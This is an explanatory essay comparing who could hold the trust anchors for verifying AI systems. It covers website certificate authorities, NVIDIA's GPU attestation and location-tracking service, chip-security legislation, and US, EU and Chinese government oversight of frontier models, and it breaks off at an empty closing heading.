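# Who should hold the trust anchors in AI verification infrastructure

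## What a trust anchor is and where AI verification relies on one

A trust anchor is a key or an institution that a checker accepts without further proof and that all later checks depend on. The term comes from computer security. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) defines it as a public key that represents some authority, together with data that limits the kinds of statement the authority covers.

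AI verification is the checking of claims about AI systems, such as that a data center runs only the software its operator declared, that a file of model weights is the one the developer released, or that an outside evaluator really tested a model. Customers and regulators can seldom check these claims themselves, so they rely on certificates. A certificate is only as reliable as the body that issued it, and that body is only as reliable as the judgment of whoever approved it. This chain ends with the root holder, the party that controls the last key or office and that nobody checks in the same way. New proposals keep adding such positions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) would let AI agents run companies that humans own, and each corporate act would carry a digital certificate traceable to the owner. A bank dealing with such a company would depend on whoever kept the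 register of owners.

### One certificate, from root key to browser

The certificates that secure websites are the largest working example. Certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for which key belongs to which website, issue tens of millions of these certificates a day, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*.

Trust anchors build on digital signatures, which use a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps one key private, publishes the other, and uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since, but this check does not establish that the message is true.

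A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and for the formulas now in use, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Signers therefore sign the hash rather than the whole file, and a checker can compare two large sets of model weights by comparing their hashes, which are only a few dozen characters long.

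A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) sets out the standard format and the procedure for checking a chain of certificates. For example, a website may get its certificate from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority. In one of Let's Encrypt's default chains, an intermediate key named YR1 signs the website's certificate, and a newer root key, Root YR, signs the certificate for YR1. Browser makers had not yet accepted Root YR as of August 2026, so an older root, ISRG Root X1, also signs a certificate for Root YR. The website sends these certificates to the visitor's browser, which checks each signature with the public key from the certificate above. The browser stops checking at ISRG Root X1 because that key is already in its root store, the list of certificate authorities it accepts.

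Let's Encrypt keeps its root keys offline, so a thief who broke into the machines that issue certificates every day would get only an intermediate key, which Let's Encrypt can revoke using the root key. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a rulebook that certificate authorities and browser makers write together, forbid signing ordinary website certificates with a root key.

Revocation is the withdrawal of a certificate or key before it expires. Under the same rulebook, an authority has 24 hours to revoke a website's certificate once it has evidence that someone else has the site's private key, and five days for faults such as inaccurate information. It has seven days to revoke an intermediate's certificate. But revocation has no effect until the information reaches the browser. Browsers used to check each certificate with the authority, which also disclosed to the authority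 what sites a person was visiting. Firefox now downloads a compressed list of all known revocations and updates it every 12 hours. Chrome's daily list held about 1% of some four million revocations, by Mozilla's count in 2025, so a browser may go on accepting a certificate after the authority has revoked it. Expiry limits how long this can continue. Since March 2026 no new website certificate may last longer than 200 days, and from March 2029 the limit will be 47 days.

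No higher key can revoke a root, so the browser maker can only remove it from its list of trusted roots. According to Gable (2025), in *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates*, ISRG Root X1 is valid for twenty years, until 2035. Yet Let's Encrypt expects browsers to stop accepting it around June 2030, because Google, under its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), removes any root whose key is more than fifteen years old. The browser maker's limit, rather than the expiry date the authority put on the certificate, will therefore determine how long the root is accepted.

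### The same roles for devices and for institutions

Attestation applies this machinery to hardware. A device produces a signed report about its identity and the software it is running. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has published an architecture for attestation as RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It divides the work among five main roles.

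- The attester is the device that reports. It hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes.
- The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure and sign reliably, for instance by certifying a key that exists only inside the chip.
- The reference value provider, often the manufacturer again, publishes the measurements of approved software.
- The verifier compares the device's report with the endorsements and the reference values, and issues a result.
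- The relying party is whoever acts on the result, by its own rules: a customer deciding whether to send confidential data, for example, or a regulator deciding whether an operator has kept its word.

The verifier stores the endorser's key as one trust anchor, and the relying party stores the verifier's key as the other. One organization may fill several of these roles, as NVIDIA does for its own AI chips.

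Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested hardware attestation on records of what an AI agent had done. The experiment used an emulated security chip and a stand-in fingerprint instead of a real model file, so it tested the protocol but not any real chip. The verifier reported a mismatch when Sokolov swapped the fingerprint, and rejected an old report as stale when Sokolov replayed it. Sokolov concedes that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", since one must now trust the chip vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence.

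People and institutions can fill any of these roles. Birkholz and colleagues compare the verifier to a passport office. A citizen brings a birth certificate, the office examines it and issues a passport, and the immigration desk accepts the passport without asking for the birth certificate. An accreditor, which decides who may act as a certifier, stands above auditors as a root key stands above certificates. It approves an auditor, the auditor certifies a developer, and a customer who has never heard of the auditor can look it up on the accreditor's list. If the accreditor removes the auditor from the list, the auditor's certificates lose their standing, much as a certificate chain does when a browser removes its root.

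Keys and institutions also depend on each other. When Let's Encrypt generated its new roots in September 2025, an independent accountant gave an opinion on the procedure, and the rulebook requires such a report for every new root. Let's Encrypt's *ISRG 2025 Key Generation Report* (2025) covers the generation of the keys in Utah but expressly excludes the quality of the organization's other services. Anyone can check a signature in milliseconds and get the same answer, but the customer at the end of the chain has no formula for judging whether an accountant was thorough enough.

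### Five powers and three ways to go wrong

A root holder can have up to five powers, which different organizations could hold separately. Admitting means deciding who may act as a certifier. SECOM (2026), an incident report by the Japanese certificate authority, disclosed that Chrome's root program objected in August 2026 that SECOM had linked two of its roots in a way that added another organization's authorities to Chrome's list without permission. Certifying means issuing the signed statement, as Let's Encrypt does for websites.

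Refusing means turning an applicant away or declining to accept what a certifier has issued. Firmaprofesional (2026), another certificate authority, reported that Chrome had found intermediates under Firmaprofesional's root that broke a rule limiting such roots to websites. Chrome set a cut-off of September 30, 2026. Under Google's policy, Chrome accepts certificates issued before a cut-off until they expire and rejects later ones. This was therefore a refusal rather than a revocation, which would have withdrawn certificates already issued.

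The remaining power is setting the standard. The schedule of shorter certificate lifetimes came from an April 2025 ballot, which 25 of the 30 voting certificate issuers supported (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). Google acknowledges that no single organization, Google included, can grant exceptions to the common rulebook. But Google can add its own rules. From September 2027, for example, Chrome will accept at most two roots from any one owner. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) likewise announced new requirements meant to make authorities' operations easier to audit.

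Any of these powers can go wrong through capture, abuse or plain failure. Capture means that a certifier or accreditor comes to serve the interests of those it should check. The usual example is an auditor who goes easy on a paying client. Abuse means using certifying power for something other than its stated purpose, such as spying, exclusion or political pressure. Plain failure covers honest mistakes, broken software and stolen keys. In May 2026, for example, Let's Encrypt halted all issuance for about two and a half hours because some new intermediate certificates lacked required fields, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting. The three problems call for different remedies. Paying auditors out of a public fund might reduce capture, but it would do nothing about a stolen key.

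The number of holders who must act together also changes the danger. In an any-of-n arrangement, any one of *n* holders can issue a valid certificate alone. The web works this way, by and large, since a browser will accept a certificate for a given site from any authority on its list. In a k-of-n arrangement at least *k* of the *n* must act together. Suppose each holder has a chance *p* of going bad in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody can issue a false certificate is then

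any-of-n: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

k-of-n: the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders out of *n*. With *p* at 1% and thirty holders, about as many as voted in that ballot, any-of-n gives 26%. A 3-of-5 arrangement gives roughly one in 100,000. The price is that holders can obstruct. Any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block a certificate, so three of the five are enough, whereas under any-of-n an applicant is shut out only if all thirty say no. The independence assumption carries much of the weight here. If one government can lean on all five holders at once, the small number means very little.

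The two arrangements can also be nested. The common rulebook requires several people to take part when an authority generates its keys, and none of them may hold the whole secret. This protects each authority against a rogue employee, but the web is still exposed if an authority itself goes rogue.

### Who holds the powers in late 2026

Of the four systems compared here, website certificates and hardware attestation have well-defined anchors, while model registries and AI evaluators have looser ones. A model registry is a record of AI models and their files, kept by a company, a project or a state. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, runs one, and the Cyberspace Administration of China keeps a state register of generative AI services. AI evaluators have no equivalent of a root store that everyone uses. Under the European Union's AI Act, a national authority designates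 the bodies that may certify certain high-risk systems, though the duties behind those certificates are still being phased in. California has its own law on verifiers. Developers of general-purpose models largely choose their own outside evaluators.

| Power | Website certificates | Model registries | Accreditation of AI evaluators (EU AI Act) | Hardware attestation (NVIDIA chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
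| Admitting certifiers | Browser and operating system makers | The registry's operator: Hugging Face, or the Chinese agency | The national authority | NVIDIA for device keys; the relying party chooses a verifier |
| Certifying | Any accepted certificate authority | The developer vouches for its own files; a state agency may approve an entry | The designated body | NVIDIA endorses the device; NVIDIA or another verifier signs the result |
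| Refusing | Browser makers; authorities can also turn applicants away | The operator | The designated body; the authority can refuse to designate | The verifier and the relying party |
| Setting the standard | CA/Browser Forum, plus each browser maker's policy | The operator's terms, or state rules | EU law and European standards bodies | NVIDIA through its reference values; verifiers and relying parties through their policies |
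| Revoking | Authorities revoke certificates; browser makers drop roots | The operator delists; copies already downloaded remain | The designated body withdraws certificates; the authority withdraws designations | NVIDIA |

Assigning these powers differently gives seven answers to the question of who should hold the anchors. In the hardware column, one company already has a role in most of these powers, and one answer is to leave them with the chip makers. A national government could take them over, as the Chinese agency has for its register. Licensed independent verifiers could do the certifying under a public accreditor, roughly as in the EU column. Or those who rely on the certificates could choose the certifiers, as browser makers do on their users' behalf.

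Other answers focus on how the holder acts. Several holders could share one key, so that none of them can sign alone. Public logs could open every certificate or model release to outside inspection while leaving the keys where they are. Rival states could also hold the anchor jointly. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a data center that the states have mutually verified, under agreements in which a state may have to prove its own compliance while checking everyone else's.

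## The case for chip makers, who run compute attestation today

Chip makers already hold the trust anchors, so leaving the anchors with them would require no new institution. NVIDIA puts an identity key in its graphics processing units (GPUs) at the factory and runs the services that check it. These GPUs are used for much of the world's AI training.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a hospital rents GPUs from a cloud company to run an AI model on patient records. Before sending any data, it wants to know that the chips are genuine and that the cloud company cannot read what they process. NVIDIA sells a confidential computing mode that isolates the data on a chip from whoever operates the machine. Intel runs its own verification service, and documentation from NVIDIA and Intel (2026) describes roughly the following check.

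1. During manufacture, NVIDIA gives each GPU its own pair of keys and a certificate chain that leads up to NVIDIA's root. The private key stays in the chip.
2. The hospital's software generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and asks the GPU for evidence. The fresh nonce stops the cloud company from replaying an old report.
3. The GPU measures its firmware and settings, then signs the measurements together with the nonce. NVIDIA's driver, on the same server, hands over the signed report and the certificates.
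4. The software sends them to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks the signature and the certificate chain. A separate NVIDIA service reports whether each certificate is valid, revoked or unknown.
5. NRAS compares the measurements with reference values from the Reference Integrity Manifest service, where NVIDIA publishes the known-good states of its firmware and drivers.
6. NRAS returns a signed pass or fail, and the hospital's software decides whether to send the records.

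In the IETF's terms, NVIDIA is the endorser, the reference value provider and the verifier, and the attester is an NVIDIA chip running an NVIDIA driver. The only outside party is the hospital, which is the relying party.

In a sample attestation result that Intel publishes, two GPUs pass checks such as secure startup, disabled debugging, and matching driver and firmware versions. These checks don't identify the AI model on the chip or show how it behaves. The GPU certificate in the sample expires on December 31, 9999, so expiry gives no protection if someone copies a chip's key. Protection then depends on NVIDIA revoking the certificate and on verifiers checking its current status.

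A GPU alone cannot protect the records, because they pass through the server's main processor first. The hospital also has to attest a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off software environment on that processor, which then sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU. If the processor is Intel's, the hospital depends on Intel's root as well as NVIDIA's.

Intel's Trust Authority service can verify the processor's evidence itself, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, NRAS. If NRAS is unavailable, Trust Authority issues no result. Intel also offers a local verifier that compares the GPU's measurements without calling NRAS, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. An outsider can run this verifier and refuse firmware that NVIDIA approves, but has no independent basis for approving firmware that NVIDIA does not list.

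Intel and AMD let customers do more of the verification themselves for their main processors. Both publish the certificates for their chips, and anyone can check an attestation report with open-source tools instead of asking the maker to verify it. The customer works out the expected measurement of its own virtual machine, so the maker supplies reference values only for the layers underneath, though it still holds the root key.

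### What the license terms give each side

NVIDIA also sets the terms on which others use its services. Developers may use them for free, but NVIDIA's *End-user License Agreement* requires a commercial license to offer them in a paid service. The details are in the *Product-Specific Terms for NVIDIA Confidential Computing*, which NVIDIA (2026) last modified in September.

Under these terms, NVIDIA collects the attestation data, records of the service's use, and telemetry from the software. It may also collect IP addresses and the certificates that identify individual GPUs, so it can learn which chip someone is checking and from which internet address. NVIDIA promises to delete all this data when it no longer needs it. The terms also let cloud companies keep local copies of the reference values and certificate statuses, much as Firefox does with revocations. A company that does this must publish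 how often it refreshes the copies, tell its customers promptly about revocations, and not alter anything it presents as NVIDIA's output. Caching should reduce what NVIDIA learns, but a revocation may arrive late.

NVIDIA's product terms allow the company or an independent auditor to inspect a customer's usage records, normally no more than once a year, and a customer who has underpaid by more than 5% also pays for the audit. The terms give customers no matching right to inspect how NVIDIA guards its root key. Certificate authorities for websites face stricter rules, which require reports from accountants.

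One clause does protect the hospital, by forbidding a cloud company to stop its customers, directly or indirectly, from using the attestation services straight from NVIDIA. This matters because the cloud company has the most to gain from a false result.

### Why the makers might be the right holders

The physical argument for the makers is the hardest to get around. A chip's signature is worth something only if nobody else has the key, and the best time to make sure of that is during manufacture, before the chip has passed through a distributor, a server builder and a cloud company. An outside body that certified the chip later could record the public key, but it could not tell whether someone had copied the private one along the way. (NVIDIA contracts out the fabrication of its chips, chiefly to TSMC in Taiwan, so "the maker" already covers more than one company.)

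Makers also know what the firmware should be. NVIDIA generates its reference manifests when it builds the GPU's firmware, so they can be ready when a new version ships. A separate publisher would have to get the values from NVIDIA anyway, or rebuild the firmware from source code that NVIDIA does not publish. If the publisher's list fell behind, verifiers would reject chips that had installed the latest security fix.

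Chip makers also have a financial reason to be honest that a ministry or an accreditor lacks, because they have customers to lose. A company that sells to banks, hospitals and foreign governments would lose a great deal of money if anyone caught it signing false reports or hiding a control in its hardware.

The strength of this last argument depends on who is relying on the report. The hospital's rent helps pay for the GPUs, so NVIDIA gains by giving the hospital an honest answer. But an export-control official who wants to know whether a cloud company has moved its GPUs to China doesn't pay for any of them, and an honest answer may lose NVIDIA a buyer.

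### Fleet Intelligence, from option to requirement

Smuggling has brought that conflict before Congress. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that smugglers are getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said the company had complied with export controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting profits for years at the expense of national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

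NVIDIA's main technical answer to smuggling began as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, which it announced in December 2025. The service would track power use, temperature and errors, and customers could read the source code of the program that gathered the data. In the same announcement, NVIDIA denied that its GPUs contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

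By May 2026 the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, was generally available and free. It had gained a daily integrity check, which uses the attestation steps above. NRAS sends the pass-or-fail result to Fleet Intelligence, where the operator can view it on a dashboard or download it in a report. The service monitors three generations of chips, but NVIDIA supports attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on Hopper, which includes the H100.

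On November 30, three days before Huang's testimony, NVIDIA announced that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. NVIDIA now describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

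Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) pointed out that NVIDIA did not give a start date, list the chips covered or say what happens to an operator who declines. NVIDIA also did not explain how the tool establishes location. Attestation proves which chip is responding, but not where it is. In the May version, the dashboard only grouped machines that the operator had enrolled at the same site. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses signal delays, which would be much better evidence than the operator's word.

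Buyers may not resist much. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia. The executive worried about another hurdle for honest customers but would adopt the tool at once if it helped them get approval for GPUs, which is some evidence in the chip makers' favor. A company that controls the supply of a scarce product can impose a check across borders in months, while a treaty might take years. NVIDIA can also drop the check as quickly, because the requirement rests on its own policy.

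### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress would legally require a check of this kind. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would apply to advanced chips in two export-control categories, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would have to equip these chips with a "chip security mechanism" and report signs of diversion or tampering.

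The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would not require the mechanism to involve a key in the chip. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site would also qualify, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), writing as a lay reader of the bill, objects that an operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first. Rehman also shows that Commerce would have a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original text. It would have two years to assess stronger ones and up to two more to impose them, so these might arrive four years after the bill became law.

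As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill, and negotiators were considering including it in the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of bills that would tighten limits on sales of advanced chips to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately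 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

This is one legislator's recollection, and Foster wants the bill to pass. But less than three weeks later NVIDIA chose to impose a location tool on foreign neoclouds, which is hard to reconcile with the view that tracking cannot be done. The episode also bears on the makers' claim to special knowledge. They know best what their chips can do, but if Foster is right, their trade association gave the public a more pessimistic account of those capabilities than he heard in private.

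### How well location verification works

The method with most support among specialists relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes trusted "landmark servers" at known places. A landmark sends a signal to the chip, the chip answers with its authenticated identity, and the landmark times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so

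distance ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and *t* is the time for the round trip. If a chip answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away, and so not in mainland China. Slow networks add delay, which makes the estimate less precise, but they cannot make a distant chip look close. Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute, since its signals do not get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

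The most thorough assessment of methods for tracking chips is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They favor a central system that pings chips, with physical inspections to follow up leads. They expect its cost to be significant but feasible, and they expect it to make smuggling more expensive. They also think the method's shortcomings have had too little attention.

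Locating a chip by ping is accurate to about 20 miles at best, or roughly a fifth of a millisecond in round-trip time, according to Voltgrid News, which was relaying another outlet's account of CSET's work. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell neighboring data centers apart. A ping also cannot show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The example supports combining location with checks on who rents the machines, but not the article's stronger conclusion that tracking is not feasible at scale. The Commerce Department issued rules on remote access in November.

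CSET suggests that the chip's maker could be the single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, though BIS or a trusted third party could also do this. For the landmark and reporting servers, it recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. Under this plan, NVIDIA would still endorse the chips, but someone else would do the measuring. That separation seems right wherever the relying party is checking on the maker's customers. By contrast, when an operator submits a dashboard report from Fleet Intelligence, the company under audit is handing over a result that its own supplier produced.

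### What a doubtful buyer can do

If a browser drops a certificate authority, the websites that used it can get new certificates elsewhere, often within minutes. A GPU owner can't switch this way. Only NVIDIA endorses the key in an NVIDIA chip, so a relying party that stopped trusting NVIDIA would have to reject the chip itself, and its replacement would come with another maker's root. In the notation used earlier, *n* is 1 for any given chip, which limits the risk of a false certificate to that of a single holder. But that holder can also refuse everyone, and they would have no other holder to turn to.

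Foreign buyers also worry that the hardware might contain controls they cannot find. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator met with NVIDIA over what it called "serious security issues" in the company's chips (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The accusation concerned the H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said that US AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in NVIDIA's chips, but did not name the experts. NVIDIA denies that its chips have these capabilities.

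A claim from unnamed experts is weak evidence, and China has its own reasons to steer buyers toward domestic chips. But buyers cannot confirm NVIDIA's denial by inspecting the chips, because much of what matters is in closed firmware and in the silicon. NVIDIA's conduct since then has given these buyers more reason for concern. Within a year, a service that it introduced as optional became compulsory for some of them. The company is also setting up a national security team that will deal with the US intelligence community. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's board heard from senior US officials before it reinstated Huang as chief executive in November 2026. None of this shows that a backdoor exists, but it does suggest that a foreign government would be unwise to treat NVIDIA's root of trust as independent of the US government.

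Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill rules out such controls. *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the passage it quotes only prevents anyone from construing the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing. A maker could still add one. Foster also intends to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which advanced GPUs would need a license to operate, verified before a chip could connect.

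A different weakness is that someone who possesses the hardware may be able to extract its attestation keys. Researchers have done this with commercial processors, and a smuggler has the same physical access they had. The makers' best reply is that they can revoke a stolen key and design a stronger chip, and that extracting a key is slower and more expensive than forging a shipping document. That is reassuring if the attacker is a thief who wants one company's data, but less so if it is a state with thousands of smuggled chips. NVIDIA can revoke only the keys it knows have been copied, and such a state has a reason to hide which ones those are.

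Open-source designs address some of the doubts about hidden controls, because anyone can inspect them for flaws or hidden functions. Such designs exist for the root of trust, the small block of a chip that holds the identity key and measures the first firmware to run. Google and the nonprofit lowRISC began one, OpenTitan, in 2019. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA presented another, Caliptra, which chip designers can build into larger processors. Caliptra also lets a buyer add its own random data after delivery. The chip uses this data to derive a further identity key, which the buyer can certify under its own root. Secrets leaked earlier from the factory are not enough to reconstruct that key.

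This reduces the maker's control but does not end it. The open block is part of a much larger chip whose design remains secret, and someone must still certify at the factory that a given chip contains the published design. To check that independently, a buyer would have to take sample chips apart. A hospital cannot do this, but a government laboratory, or several rival governments working together, might be able to.

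## The case for a national government

A national government has several advantages as the root holder besides its ability to inspect chips. It can compel access to a model, and it knows about threats that it cannot make public. It also answers to voters and courts, and it does not depend on fees from the companies it certifies.

### What a state has that a company lacks

A private evaluator works with the developer's permission. The developer chooses which version of a model the evaluator sees and for how long, and can end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. In car safety, by contrast, the US highway safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The agency can buy a car from a dealer like anyone else, but an evaluator cannot buy a model that its developer has not released.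 If the developer objects, only a law can give the evaluator access to that model.

To judge whether a model would really help someone attack a power grid, an evaluator has to know what attackers can already do without it. Intelligence agencies hold much of that information in secret, and every private auditor they shared it with would increase the risk of a leak.

Chief Justice John Roberts made the accountability argument in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a ruling on the president's power to fire officials. He wrote that when the government uses its power poorly, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire." A hospital that distrusts NVIDIA's root key has no vote on who runs NVIDIA. A developer that thinks a government certifier has treated it unlawfully can also go to court.

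The argument about money is simpler: an evaluator whose salary comes from taxes loses no income by failing a model.

### The United States: review by consent

The US government has so far used almost none of its power to compel. Its main evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them.

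President Trump added a second layer with an executive order on June 2, 2026, which works roughly as follows.

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified benchmarks for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold. They had 60 days to do this, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.
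2. The NSA, after consulting other agencies, decides which models cross the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. An earlier version asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).
4. Some operators of critical infrastructure also get early access, which gives them time to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

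The government cannot use this process to stop a release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) gives more weight to what the order creates, including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. A later president or Congress could make the same process mandatory without designing it again.

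Congress is discussing a much larger role for CAISI. The most detailed plan is the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies that develop such models and have over $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed private verifier every six months and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. CAISI would license the verifiers, write the rules for their audits, read the reports and revoke licenses. It could also order extra audits and refer violations to the attorney general, who could ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million a day.

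The verifier would have to judge whether the developer's precautions reduce catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as help with a biological weapon. No test can settle how much benefit justifies such a risk. Whoever writes the audit rules would therefore have wide discretion, which is an argument for giving the job to someone the public can remove.

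In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. The bill also includes independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

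### The European Union: powers to demand and to fine

The EU's member states have pooled some of these powers. The AI Office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American draft. Once a developer knows that a model will pass this threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

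Under the act, the Commission can enforce these duties from August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, including through its source code, or appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce them.

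A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, advises the office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a formal alert. The Commission does not have to act on it, but the alert gives people outside the civil service a recognized way to prompt an investigation.

The Commission does not certify general-purpose models. Developers assess their own, and many have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how, although Meta refused. The EU's public database covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than general-purpose models. Providers enter their own systems, and no official approves the entries first, so an entry shows only what the provider has declared. Systems for policing and border control are listed in a non-public section. The duty to register is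 part of the AI Act's high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

The EU is weakest on secret knowledge. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Office has no intelligence agency of its own to tell it what attackers can do.

### China: registration before release

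Of all states, China comes closest to certifying models itself. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register if they offer the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion or mobilize people. They apply to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews the application and passes it to the national office. The agency adds approved services to a public list, and companies must display the registration number in their products. The list held 302 services at the end of 2024 and has grown since. Companies that build on a registered model go through a lighter local procedure, and models used only internally are exempt.

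Public technical requirements from 2024 set the pass marks. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and in a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. A national standard built on these requirements took effect in November 2025. The first category of unacceptable content is anything that violates "core socialist values", so registration largely certifies political reliability. The public list identifies a service by its name and company but doesn't include a hash of the weights, so a customer cannot tell whether the model running today is the one the agency reviewed.

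| Power | US, June 2026 order | US, House draft | EU, general-purpose models | China, public services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting certifiers | None | CAISI licenses verifiers | The Commission can appoint experts for its own evaluations | The agency certifies directly |
| Certifying | Agencies test; no public certificate | Licensed verifiers report to CAISI | Developers assess their own models | The agency registers the service |
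| Refusing | None | CAISI can reject a verifier but not a model | The Commission can restrict a model already on sale | The agency can withhold registration before release |
| Setting the standard | The NSA and other agencies, in secret | CAISI and the Commerce Department | EU law, with a voluntary code | State standards bodies |
| Revoking | None | CAISI revokes licenses | The Commission can order a recall | The agency can suspend the service |

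None of these governments has all the advantages on which the case for a state rests. The United States has the secret knowledge but lets developers decline. The EU can compel developers, and courts can overrule it, but it lacks the secret knowledge. China has the secret knowledge and can compel developers, but voters cannot remove the officials in charge, and its courts answer to the same party as the agency.

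### A framework that the public has not seen

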